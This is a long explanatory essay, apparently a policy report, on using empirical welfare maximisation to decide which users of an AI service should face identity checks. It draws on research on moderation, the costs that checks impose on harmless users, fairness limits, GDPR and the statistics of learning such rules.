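Some people react to a penalty by behaving worse. Gleason and colleagues describe research on Reddit's removal of 2,000 communities, after which 15.6% of the participants left the site. Many of those who stayed became less toxic, but about 5% became more so. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that no moderation action works equally well for all users and in all settings. For targeting, I would conclude only that effects differ between users and that nobody can assume in advance which users will respond most.

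Ordinary records can also be misleading. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) compared people whom moderators had blocked for more than a day with people blocked for a day or less, and found no significant difference in reoffending. This may reflect a real difference between communities, but moderators probably give longer blocks to people they expect to reoffend, which would hide any benefit of the longer blocks. Of the users blocked for more than a day, 30% quit within a month, compared with 24% of the others.

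### Bans and pass rates

Platforms often publish how many accounts they have removed. Facebook reported banning almost 13.7 billion fake accounts between October 2017 and June 2020 (Gratian, 2021, *The Fake Account Problem on Social Media Platforms*). That is far more than the number of people alive, so many of the accounts must have come from the same operators trying again. The total would rise if Facebook got better at catching fakes, but also if fakes became easier to create. An AI company's count of banned accounts is similarly hard to interpret, because it doesn't measure what would have happened without the bans.

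The share of users who pass a check is just as hard to interpret. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020) explains how Facebook tests the challenges it sets for suspected fake accounts, such as confirming a phone number. If more accounts pass a new version of a challenge, it may be easier for honest people, or attackers may have learned how to beat it. Human reviewers judged about a third of the accounts that had passed in September 2018 to be abusive and only a quarter to be genuine. The rest had done too little to classify.

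Facebook therefore gives different versions of a challenge to different groups of accounts, waits to see what the accounts do, and uses a model to sort them into probably good, probably bad and too inactive to tell. In May 2019, 68% of the accounts the model called abusive were abusive, and it caught 62% of the abusive ones. That is accurate enough to show whether one version lets through more abusers than another, but not to justify punishing anyone. Human reviewers then confirm the promising results. Facebook ran more than 120 experiments this way in less than a year.

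An early version of the model treated having a mobile number on file as a sign that an account was genuine. But users had to provide a number to pass the text-message challenge, so any experiment that sent more people to that challenge would have seemed to produce more genuine accounts. An AI provider would make the same mistake if it counted users as safer because they were verified.

Kozlov and colleagues don't report how much misuse each challenge prevented. Their tests mainly compare one challenge with another, among accounts that Facebook already suspected. For some successful changes, Facebook kept a small group of accounts on the old version after making the new one the default. Comparing the two groups revealed three cases in which attackers had adapted, so an effect measured early may not last.

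### Evidence from AI services

A change to the chatbot Grok provides one before-and-after comparison. Around the start of 2026, people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. On 9 January its developer, xAI, limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. A paywall resembles an identity check in some ways, since users have to pay and usually have to give payment details.

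The research group AI Forensics examined 20,000 images that Grok produced on X between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

The paywall may have caused much of this drop, but without a control group we can't tell how much. On 14 January, xAI announced that it had also blocked edits putting real people in revealing clothes for all users, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). That block may already have been partly in effect when AI Forensics took its second sample, and the public outcry may also have put users off. A fall in the share of images also doesn't mean that the total number fell. The paywall didn't cover Grok's separate app, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI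 Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), and AI Forensics found that the app and website could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X.

There is also some evidence of the burden on AI users. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses social media posts to classify harms from AI, including wrongful bans by automated systems. People complained of losing their conversation histories, paid subscriptions and tools they needed for work, often without being able to reach a human. These complaints are good evidence of how a mistaken ban can harm someone, but not of how common mistakes are or how much misuse the same systems prevented.

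### Applying the results to AI users

The finding most likely to carry over to chatbots is that small obstacles and clear warnings put off casual offenders. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a scam on a whim is much like a wiki vandal or an angry commenter. Professional criminals are more like people who run fake accounts, who expect checks and look for ways around them.

The size of the effects probably won't carry over to AI services. The wiki results measure the effect of requiring an account, which many AI services already do, and requiring a passport as well could deter more people or fewer. The effects on bystanders may also be smaller, because most conversations with a chatbot are private. An exception is a business whose customers all lose access when the provider suspends the whole organisation. Misuse is also harder to observe on an AI service than on a public forum. For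 example, if someone uses a chatbot to write a phishing email, the harm happens elsewhere and the provider may never hear of it.

The number of good uses lost for each bad one prevented depends heavily on how common misuse is among the people checked. Suppose a check deterred 77% of bad uses and 34% of good ones, as the account requirement did on the wikis. If one use in 1,000 is bad, then of every 10,000 uses the check would prevent about 8 bad ones and lose about 3,400 good ones, or 440 good uses for each bad one prevented. If one use in five is bad, it would lose fewer than two good uses for each bad one prevented. How to weigh a lost good use against a prevented bad one is a separate question, but this difference is a strong reason not to impose such a check on everyone.

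None of these studies learned a detailed targeting rule. They compared first-time with repeat offenders, or more toxic with less toxic users, whereas an AI provider would want to know how effects vary with account age, type of request and many other factors. Kozlov and colleagues suggest that if Facebook could tell automated fake accounts from those run by hand, it could give the automated ones puzzles that only humans find easy and the manual ones checks that take up a person's time.

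## What should count as welfare when checks burden harmless users?

The wikis that began requiring accounts lost about six good edits for each bad one they avoided. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much damage a bad edit does. EWM can't determine that, because it maximises whatever outcome the provider gives it. The provider therefore makes most of its ethical choices when it defines the outcome. An outcome that counts only confirmed misuse leaves out everyone the safeguards inconvenience, and one that counts only revenue leaves out the victims of scams.

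### Building the outcome

So far, the outcome has recorded only whether an account goes 90 days without confirmed misuse. On that measure, a check is worthwhile if it prevents any misuse at all, and a provider with enough reviewers would check everybody it could influence. A fuller outcome puts a value on the harm and includes the burden of the check:

Y = −(v·M + S + B)

M is the number of incidents in which the user harms other people, and v is the value of avoiding one. S is any harm the user suffers from the service. B is the burden of the check, which is zero for users who don't face one. The parts need a common unit, and money is convenient.

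Identity checks mainly reduce M, while the teen version of ChatGPT mainly reduces S. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These limits may protect a 14-year-old, but they count towards B for an adult who ends up in the teen version by mistake.

The figures below, for an identity check, are invented.

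| Burden | Working | Average per check |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 5 minutes at $24 an hour | $2.00 |
| Lost legitimate use | 2% of users give up something worth $100 | $2.00 |
| Loss of privacy | 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that costs the user $500 | $0.50 |
| Provider's cost | Fee and staff time | $1.50 |
| Total | | $6.00 |

Lost use is the hardest part to measure. Some users would have left anyway, so the provider has to compare how many leave with and without the check. A scammer's lost income shouldn't count as a loss. If a subscriber cancels, the provider loses the fee, and the user loses only what the service was worth to them beyond the fee. Adding the fee to the full value of the service would count the fee twice.

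Once benefits and costs are measured in the same unit, EWM works as before. *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2021) notes that a decision-maker without a fixed budget can maximise benefit minus cost.

### The break-even point

Let a(x) be the number of incidents that one check averts, on average, among users of type x, and let b(x) be the average burden. If the check doesn't affect S, it is worth doing when

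a(x)·v > b(x)

In the three-group example, averting one incident takes 100 checks in group A, about 33 in B and 2,000 in C. If the burden of each check is valued at $6, checks raise welfare only when averting an incident is worth more than $600 in A, about $200 in B and $12,000 in C.

If v is $1,000, the provider should check A and B but not C, even if it has reviewers to spare. Checking all 960,000 accounts in C would avert 480 incidents, worth $480,000, but would impose a burden of $5.76 million. A provider that refuses to put a price on harm still implies one by choosing whom to check. If it has reviewers to spare but checks everyone in A and nobody in C, it is acting as though averting one incident is worth the burden of somewhere between 100 and 2,000 checks.

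These thresholds include only the incidents averted in one month, but a user may verify only once and the deterrent could last longer. If it lasted a year at full strength, the threshold in C would fall from 2,000 checks to 167. But Facebook found that attackers adapted to some of its challenges, so a provider would have to measure how long the effect lasts.

Even in group B, where checks work best, 96% of the people checked would have caused no incident that month. For each incident prevented, 32 harmless users go through the check.

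### What harmless users lose

After OpenAI rolled out age prediction globally in January 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adult subscribers stuck in the restricted version. One Reddit user threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie. That user's burden would be losing the whole value of the service. OpenAI acknowledges that its predictions are "not perfect", and the age check that lets adults leave the restricted version isn't available to every account.

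TechRadar gives no error rate for adults. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system misclassified roughly 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI could catch more minors by restricting accounts on weaker evidence, but it would also restrict more adults. The right balance depends on how S for a missed teenager compares with B for a misclassified adult.

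Identity checks can fail for trivial reasons. Anthropic lists blurry photos, expired documents and technical faults, most of which delay the user by a few minutes. It also refuses temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement driving licence may have no acceptable ID.

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, lack official proof of identity, according to World Bank estimates cited by eTrade for all. The share among AI users is presumably much lower, since the total includes children and people who aren't online. UNESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification* reports that women, rural communities and less educated people are disproportionately excluded. The Integrity Institute's *Identity Verification* points out that dissidents and investigative journalists may have documents but good reasons not to show them.

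Leaks are rarer but much more serious. In September 2026, criminals were selling what they advertised as scans of 153 million driving licences from IDScan.net, a company that checks IDs for businesses. IDScan has confirmed the theft of at least 13 to 15 million, though that figure may change (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). The company kept every scan by default, and customers on its cheapest plan couldn't change that (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*). Members of Congress have since questioned several such companies about their practices, including Persona, a contractor for OpenAI and Anthropic. Nothing in the Krebs article suggests that Persona had a breach.

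Persona keeps OpenAI users' documents for at most seven days, which greatly reduces how much a thief could take at once but would help less against an intruder who keeps access. The intruder at IDScan had access for five months and apparently copied scans as they came in. Some of the stolen files included infrared and ultraviolet images, which experts told Krebs on Security could help forgers fool automated checks. A leak from one company could therefore make identity checks less effective everywhere.

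*Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (Techdirt, 2025) reports that an earlier breach, at a contractor for the chat platform Discord, exposed ID photos of users who had appealed decisions about their age. Some were presumably adults trying to correct Discord's mistake. A provider that records only how long a check takes would miss almost all of this harm.

### Can small burdens outweigh a serious harm?

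The break-even condition adds up minutes lost by thousands of people and compares the total with harm to someone else. Some philosophers reject such sums. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Scanlon argues that we should interrupt the broadcast to rescue him, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable.

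For checks aimed at grave harms, this argument favours checking more people. Someone who spends five minutes on a selfie has a weaker complaint than someone whose life an extortionist ruins, so perhaps the provider should check all of group C. But with 960,000 checks, some harmless users will almost certainly lose accounts they need for work, and theirs are the losses to compare with the victims'. If the misuse is spam, no single victim loses much, so it is hard to see how to decide without adding up losses across people.

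The opposite objection is that harmless users shouldn't be burdened because of what similar people do. One reply is that a check is not a punishment. Airports search everyone, and few travellers feel accused. The provider can also compensate users. In the example, users bear $4.50 of the $6 burden. Crediting that amount to all 20,000 accounts checked in group B would cost $90,000 a month, or $150 per incident averted. But the credit wouldn't make up for a lost account, so the objection remains strong against checks with slow or unreliable appeals. The provider should fix the appeals before expanding the checks.

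### Should the worst-off count for more?

Suppose one check costs each of 100 users $6, and another costs one of them $600 and the others nothing. The average burden is the same, but many people would consider the second check worse.

The provider could count large losses more than proportionately, for example by entering the $600 loss as $1,200. Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, call this kind of change superficial because it only changes the number recorded for each person's outcome, and welfare is still a plain average of those numbers. This helps the provider, which can still use ordinary EWM.

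Alternatively, the weight can depend on a person's rank. Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov, the econometricians who introduced EWM, developed this approach in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* (2021). One version uses the weights behind the Gini index, a common measure of inequality:

W = ∫₀¹ 2(1 − t)·q(t) dt

Here q(t) is the outcome of the person at rank t, where ranks run from 0 for the worst-off to 1 for the best-off. The weight is 2 at the bottom, 1 in the middle and 0 at the top. The first check scores −$6 and the second about −$12. The calculation is harder than for an average, because checking one user can change the ranks of others.

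*Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* considers maximising average welfare among only the worst-off share β of the population, such as the worst-off quarter. To find the best rule, a computer tries a range of thresholds. For each one, it counts each person's gain only up to the threshold, then selects the people with the largest gains for treatment.

The paper applies the method to data on 3,010 American men, assuming that the government could subsidise college for half of them. Focusing on the worst-off quarter instead of maximising the average lowered predicted wages by about 7% overall but raised them by about 19% in that quarter. The share of Black men who received the subsidy rose from 83% to nearly 100%. The objective didn't include race, but Black men had lower predicted wages without college and larger estimated gains from it. In the JTPA job-training data,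 the same change of objective made no difference. Focusing on fewer people also makes the best rule harder to learn. The paper's upper bound on regret is proportional to 1/β, where β is the fraction of people the objective focuses on, so the bound is four times as large for the worst-off quarter as for the whole population.

This method would miss many of the burdens described above, because it ranks people by the average outcome predicted for their type. If one user in a thousand loses an account, and nothing in the data distinguishes that user beforehand, the loss barely changes the average for that user's type.

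Applying any of these rankings to misuse raises another problem. In the college data, each outcome belongs to the person who receives the subsidy, but a provider's data records harm to a victim under the user who caused it. The "worst-off" records would therefore mostly belong to abusers. The provider should apply the extra weight only to S and B, and value harm to third parties separately.

### Limiting how many people a rule harms

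Another option is to cap the number of people who end up worse off. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) does this for outcomes that are either good or bad. A treatment harms someone if they would have a good outcome without it but a bad one with it. The method keeps the probability that the rule both treats and harms a new person below a chosen limit, α.

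Nobody can observe this harm directly, because it depends on how the same person would do both with and without the treatment. But among similar people, the share harmed can't exceed the share who do badly with the treatment or the share who do well without it, so the smaller of the two is an upper limit. If 8% do badly with the treatment and 95% do well without it, the treatment harms at most 8%.

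The method ranks people by expected benefit relative to possible harm. It then works down the list, using a separate set of experimental records to estimate when the possible harm would exceed α. With data from a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the models used for the ranking are wrong.

Jin and Egami tested the method on an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. They counted a belief score below 50 out of 100 afterwards as a good outcome. Using the persuasive conversation with all 667 people in the test group would have produced good outcomes for 27.4%, compared with 10.0% for a neutral conversation, but might have harmed up to 3.9%. With α set at 2.5%, the rule selected 605 people. The estimated harm fell to 2.5%, while the share of good outcomes fell only to 25.4%.

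Identity checks don't fit empirical welfare maximisation well. If welfare is measured by whether harmless users still have access next month, a check can only lower it, so the method would check nobody. A provider would need two outcomes, maximising the misuse averted while capping the number of harmless users who lose access. The harm would then be easier to measure, because nearly all of those users would have kept their access without the check. Safeguards for teenagers fit the method better because the same person receives the protection and bears the burden.

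A cap of this kind can still allow harm to many users. At 2.5%, a provider with a million users could harm 25,000 of them, and they could all belong to one group. Jin and Egami suggest applying the limit within each group to prevent this concentration.

### Unequal errors between groups

A rule might check 4% of harmless users in one country and 1% in another. Sun shows how to limit such gaps, with COMPAS as the example. American courts use this algorithm to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Sun's new rule follows COMPAS's predictions as closely as possible without allowing that disparity. The mathematics is the same as for a budget, except that the limit is on inequality instead of spending.

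A provider could satisfy such a limit by checking more harmless people in the second country, which would help nobody. Davide Viviano and Jelena Bradic avoid this in *Fair Policy Targeting* (2024). They discard any rule that could be improved for one group without making another worse off, then choose the fairest of the rest.

Checking each group at the same rate may still burden them unequally if people from one country fail more often because of their documents. Capping the gap in lost accounts would make more sense. If a check takes a few minutes, a gap of three percentage points between groups is a weak reason to let more people become victims of fraud, but the case for a cap is much stronger if checks often lead to people losing their accounts. To enforce a cap, the provider must also know which group each user belongs to, and asking users for their ethnicity would further reduce their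 privacy.

### Which characteristics may a rule use?

EWM lets a provider use a characteristic to estimate the effects of checks but leave it out of the rule that assigns them. For example, a provider could study whether checks work differently across nationalities and still exclude nationality from the rule. This offers limited protection because a user's language and time zone reveal much of the same information.

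In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts both the data and the decisions. Article 9 limits the use of sensitive data, including data about health, religion and ethnic origin. Nationality isn't on the list, but the topics someone discusses with a chatbot can reveal several kinds of sensitive data that are.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A request for a selfie is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but suspending an account that someone needs for work might be.

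A provider may not avoid this by having an employee approve whatever the rule recommends. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A provider that uses EWM for suspensions should therefore budget for reviewers who have the time and authority to disagree with the rule.

### Rare catastrophes

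Averages of past data are almost useless when most of the expected harm comes from events that haven't happened yet. Suppose one account in 100 million would help someone cause a disaster costing $100 billion, and a check would always prevent it. The expected benefit is $1,000 per check, far more than the $6 burden. But a provider with data on a million unchecked accounts has a 99% chance of seeing no disaster and estimating the benefit at zero. If it saw one, it would estimate the benefit at $100,000 per check. Focusing on the worst outcomes in the data doesn't help, because worse ones may not have happened yet.

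The provider therefore needs a *proxy*, a more common event that is related to the disaster. It could count the conversations that experts judge to give real help with a biological weapon, and multiply that count by an estimate of how often such help leads to an attack. The rule would then depend on an estimate that is largely guesswork.

Even a proxy that predicts disasters well can mislead, because a check may change the proxy without changing the risk. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a sign of danger. The drugs did so, but a trial published in 1991 found that they also increased deaths. Similarly, an identity check might sharply reduce the number of alarming conversations by scaring off the curious students who account for most of them. The danger would hardly change, because a serious attacker could use a stolen passport.

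Attackers can also avoid the proxy by splitting a project into innocent-looking questions across several accounts, while legitimate researchers who study dangerous diseases may trigger it constantly. A provider may do better to check everyone who wants access to the few capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, whatever the estimated effect. The Integrity Institute describes a similar approach on other platforms, which require identification for powerful features such as live-streaming but not for other features.

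## How does empirical welfare maximisation learn a rule from data?

Once a provider has decided what counts as welfare, it has to estimate how much of it each possible rule would produce, including rules it has never tried. Ordinary significance tests aren't enough for this. If the effect of a check on old accounts isn't statistically significant, the check may do nothing or the sample may have been too small, and the provider still has to decide whether to check those accounts.

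Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, judged rules more directly, by the welfare they yield. Manski imagined a planner who has results from a randomised experiment, sorts people by their recorded characteristics, and gives each group the treatment that worked better for it in the experiment. Finer sorting allows for more differences between people but leaves fewer people in each group, so Manski calculated how large a sample the planner needs before finer sorting helps.

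Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, extended this approach to rules of many other forms, such as a points score with a cut-off, and the resulting method is called empirical welfare maximisation.

### From welfare to a score

Let G be the set of characteristics for which a rule demands a check, so that π(x) = 1 whenever x is in G. The welfare of the rule is the average outcome if the provider checks everyone in G and nobody else:

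W(G) = E[Y(1)·1{X ∈ G} + Y(0)·1{X ∉ G}]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Because Y(1) equals Y(0) plus the treatment effect, the formula can also be written as

W(G) = E[Y(0)] + E[τ(X)·1{X ∈ G}]

The first term, welfare without any checks, is the same for every rule, so the provider can compare rules using only the second term, the *welfare gain*.

Nobody can observe the effects in that term, but the provider can estimate their average by weighting its records. Suppose it checked a random fifth of its new accounts. Each checked account can then stand in for five new accounts, so the provider multiplies its outcome by 5. It multiplies the outcome of each unchecked account by 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the same reason. In general, among accounts with characteristics x,

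E[Y·D/e(x)] = E[Y(1)]·e(x)/e(x) = E[Y(1)]

The first step requires unconfoundedness, meaning that who got the check is unrelated to how they would have fared either way. The same reasoning for unchecked accounts gives E[Y·(1 − D)/(1 − e(x))] = E[Y(0)]. Subtracting one from the other gives a score for each account i:

gᵢ = Yᵢ·Dᵢ/e(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ·(1 − Dᵢ)/(1 − e(Xᵢ))

Among accounts with characteristics x, these scores average τ(x). A single score is a very poor estimate of the effect on that account, because it uses only one of the two outcomes. The formula also divides by zero if e(x) is 0 or 1.

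EWM adds up the scores of the accounts that a rule would have checked, divides by the number of accounts n, and picks the rule with the highest result:

Ĝ = the G in the rule class that maximises (1/n)·Σ gᵢ·1{Xᵢ ∈ G}

If the outcome doesn't already include the burden of a check, the provider can subtract that burden from every score. The provider can also reweight a pilot that doesn't resemble its user base. If new accounts make up half of the pilot but a tenth of the user base, each new account should get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each old one a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

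### Eight accounts by hand

A hypothetical pilot has four new accounts and four old ones. A coin flip determines whether each account gets the check, so e(x) = 1/2, and two accounts of each kind happen to get it. The outcome Y is −1 if an account has an incident and 0 otherwise.

| Account | Age | Check | Incident | Y | Score g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | New | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
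| 3 | New | No | Yes | −1 | +2 |
| 4 | New | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Old | Yes | Yes | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | Old | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Old | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Old | No | No | 0 | 0 |

Account 3 had an incident without a check, which counts in favour of checking accounts like it: −(−1)/0.5 = +2. Account 5 had an incident despite a check, which counts against checking accounts like it: −1/0.5 = −2.

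If the rule can depend only on whether an account is new or old, there are four candidate rules. Checking only new accounts has an estimated gain of 2/8 = +0.25 per account. Checking everyone gains (2 − 2)/8 = 0, the same as checking nobody, and checking only old accounts gains −2/8 = −0.25. The EWM rule is therefore to check only new accounts.

Comparing the new accounts directly gives the same result. One of the two unchecked accounts had an incident and neither of the checked ones did, so the incident rates differ by 0.5. New accounts make up half of the pilot, so the gain is 0.25 per pilot account.

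Eight accounts prove nothing, though. Suppose the check is useless, and one new account and one old account were going to have incidents whatever the provider did. Chance then determines whether each of those two accounts gets the check, and there are four equally likely results:

- Only the old account gets it, as in the table. EWM checks new accounts, with an estimated gain of 0.25.
- Only the new account gets it. EWM checks old accounts, with an estimated gain of 0.25.
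- Neither gets it. EWM checks everyone, with an estimated gain of 0.5.
- Both get it. EWM checks nobody, with a gain of 0.

So EWM would recommend a useless check three times out of four, and the winning rule's estimated gain would average 0.25, as in the table.

This is an example of the *winner's curse*. The highest estimate is usually high partly by chance, so it overstates the chosen rule's value on average. The working-paper version of the EWM article, Kitagawa and Tetenov's *Who should be treated?* (2017), notes that this bias grows as the rule class becomes more complex. A provider can avoid the bias by learning the rule from some accounts and estimating its value on others, but this doesn't improve the rule. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) tries to address that limitation by taking the later evaluation into account when choosing the rule.

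### Recoding the outcome can change the rule

The pilot scores an incident as −1 and a clean record as 0. Scoring them as 0 and 1 instead can change which rule has the highest estimated welfare, even though this only adds 1 to every outcome.

Suppose the coin flips had assigned the check to three of the new accounts and only one of the old ones, and that there were no incidents. With the original coding, every score is 0, so every rule's estimated benefit is 0. With the new coding, every checked account scores +2 and every unchecked account scores −2. The new accounts' scores add up to 3·2 − 2 = 4, so checking them seems to gain 4/8 = 0.5 per account, even though no account had an incident.

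The problem fades in large samples, as the share of each group that gets the check approaches e(x). Kitagawa and Tetenov warn that in small samples, researchers can change the rule to some extent by changing how they code outcomes. Their remedy, which they call *demeaning*, is to subtract the sample's average outcome from every outcome before calculating the scores. In the example, every outcome is 1, so the demeaned outcomes are all 0 and the false gain disappears. In their simulations, demeaning never did much worse than the standard method, and it did much better when the average outcome was far from zero.

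How outcomes are coded matters for AI misuse because most accounts are clean. If 10% of unchecked accounts and 4% of checked ones have incidents, coding a clean record as 1 instead of 0 makes the variance of the scores about 13 times as large. A provider should either code the rare event as the non-zero value or subtract the mean from the outcomes.

### Choosing a rule class

In the pilot, the class contained only four rules. A real provider would have more characteristics to work with and would usually choose one of two forms.

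The first is a score with a cut-off. For example, the provider could check an account if

2·(flagged requests this week) − (account age in days) ≥ 10

EWM would choose the two weights and the cut-off. The provider could also require an account to pass several cut-offs at once.

The alternative is a shallow *decision tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions. A tree of depth two sorts each account using two questions. The first might be whether the account is under 30 days old. If it is, the tree could require a check after 5 flagged requests, and if not, after 40. EWM chooses the questions, the thresholds and whether to check the accounts at the end of each branch.

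Simple rules like these are easier to audit. A reviewer can read the tree above and notice that it treats a 29-day-old account very differently from a 31-day-old one. Support staff can explain the rule to a user who asks why they have to show a passport. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, add that police officers or paramedics may have to apply a rule in the field, and that a simple lookup can speed up an online service.

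Simple rules are also less likely to overfit. Suppose the eight accounts all had different ages in days and a rule could treat each age separately. EWM could then choose a rule that checks accounts exactly as old as account 3 and skips those exactly as old as account 5. This rule would fit the pilot perfectly, but we would have no reason to expect it to work on other accounts.

The best rule in a simple class may be much worse than the best rule overall. If checks work only on accounts with a moderate number of flagged requests, no single cut-off on that number can select only those accounts. EWM looks for the best rule within the class, so the provider has to choose a class that contains a good one.

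### Estimating the effects first

A provider could instead estimate τ(x) with a regression and check every user whose estimated effect exceeds the burden. Econometricians call this a *plug-in* rule. However, a regression that fits the effects well on average can still get the sign of the net effect wrong for some users.

In this invented example, a provider has equal numbers of accounts with low, medium and high counts of flagged requests. Checking an account loses $2 on balance if its count is low or medium, and gains $10 if its count is high. A straight line can't match this pattern exactly.

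| Flagged requests | True net gain per check | Best straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −$2 | −$4 |
| Medium | −$2 | +$2 |
| High | +$10 | +$8 |

For every three accounts, one of each kind, the plug-in rule checks the medium and high accounts and gains $8, while checking only the high account gains $10. Both rules are simple cut-offs, so the $2 loss comes from how the plug-in method chose between them. More data would not help the plug-in method, because a line would still be the wrong shape for τ(x). With enough data, EWM would find the better cut-off, because it compares the rules by their estimated gains without fitting a line to τ(x).

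A more flexible regression would fix this example by estimating the three effects separately. But the resulting rule can be hard to use, because it checks everyone whose estimated effect is positive, and those people may fall into scattered groups. Flexible estimates also need a lot of data when there are many characteristics. Athey and Wager point out that one can reliably find a rule close to the best in a simple class even without an accurate model of all the effects.

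### Doubly robust scores

The score g works well in a randomised pilot, where the provider knows e(x). With ordinary records, it has to estimate e(x), and errors in that estimate affect the scores. Athey and Wager therefore use the doubly robust score:

Γᵢ = m̂(Xᵢ, 1) − m̂(Xᵢ, 0) + [(Dᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) / (ê(Xᵢ)·(1 − ê(Xᵢ)))]·(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ, Dᵢ))

Here m̂(x, 1) and m̂(x, 0) are a model's predictions of the outcome with and without a check, and ê(x) is the estimated propensity score. The first two terms give the model's estimate of the effect. The last term corrects that estimate using the model's error for the account, multiplied by 1/ê(x) for a checked account and by −1/(1 − ê(x)) for an unchecked one.

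Suppose a model predicts incidents in 4% of new accounts with a check and 10% without one. For account 3, the predicted effect is −0.04 − (−0.10) = 0.06. The model predicted −0.10 and the outcome was −1, so the prediction error is −0.90 and the correction is −0.90·(−2) = 1.80. Adding the correction to the predicted effect gives a doubly robust score of 1.86, compared with 2 for the simple score.

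If the outcome model is right, its errors average out to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the scores. If the propensity score is right, the correction removes the outcome model's bias on average. If both are wrong, the scores can be biased, though the bias is small when both are nearly right. Neither version removes the bias that can arise when reviewers chose accounts for reasons missing from the records.

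A flexible model can undermine the correction by memorising the data. If it had memorised account 3's incident, its error for that account would be close to zero, and so would the correction. *Cross-fitting* prevents this. The provider splits its accounts into, say, ten parts and makes the predictions for each part with models trained on the other nine, so no account's outcome affects its own predictions. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) stresses that this differs from ordinary cross-validation because it is used to build the scores, not to tune the models.

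Athey and Wager tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme that gave welfare recipients education and help with finding jobs. They used data on 19,170 people from four counties. Each county had run its own randomised trial and treated a different share of participants. Athey and Wager pooled the counties and ignored these differences to imitate observational data. Simply comparing treated and untreated people gave an average gain of $208 in income per quarter. The doubly robust estimate was $141, close to the $146 they obtained using the true share treated in each county.

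They then learned rules from the pooled data and tested them on people left out of the learning. On the paper's measure of improvement, trees of depth two reached $80 a quarter with doubly robust scores and $29 with simple weighted scores. A flexible plug-in rule reached $63. Each figure has a standard error of about $28, so this is only modest evidence that doubly robust scores produce better rules.

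In a randomised pilot on rare misuse, doubly robust scores would probably improve precision only slightly. With the incident rates above, even a perfect model of the average outcome would reduce the variance of new accounts' scores by only about 7%, because most of the variation comes from which few accounts have incidents. Doubly robust scores would be more useful for past records, where the provider has to estimate how it chose whom to check.

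### Finding the best rule

After calculating the scores, the provider must then search the rule class. This is easy for a single cut-off on one characteristic, because the result changes only when the cut-off passes a value in the data. The search is harder for a rule that uses a score with several weights, because the estimated gain stays constant as the weights change slightly, then jumps when an account crosses the cut-off. Methods that improve a rule by small steps therefore get stuck.

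Kitagawa and Tetenov use *integer programming*, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. They give each account a variable zᵢ, which is 1 if the rule checks it and 0 if not, and look for the weights β that maximise Σ gᵢ·zᵢ subject to

Xᵢ·β/Cᵢ < zᵢ ≤ 1 + Xᵢ·β/Cᵢ

The points score Xᵢ·β includes the cut-off, so the rule checks an account when its score is zero or more. Cᵢ is a constant larger than the absolute value of any possible score, which keeps the fraction between −1 and 1. The left-hand inequality forces zᵢ to be 1 when the score is zero or more, and the right-hand one forces it to be 0 when the score is negative. Standard software can then find the exact maximum without trying every combination. In Kitagawa and Tetenov's applications, imposing both inequalities on every account made the calculation 10 to 40 times faster than an earlier version that used only one of them.

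For trees, the R package policytree tries every possible first question. *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (2025) explains that, for each one, the package finds the best tree for the accounts on either side and adds the two results. This also gives an exact answer, but the amount of computation grows quickly with depth. With 20 characteristics that each take 1,000 values, there are about 20,000 first questions, and a tree of depth two involves hundreds of millions of second questions. The paper introduces fastpolicytree, a faster package for the same task.

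Common machine-learning methods avoid this work by choosing one question at a time or replacing the gain with a smoother quantity. These methods may find good rules, but the EWM guarantees apply only to rules that reach the maximum or get very close to it.

### The job-training application

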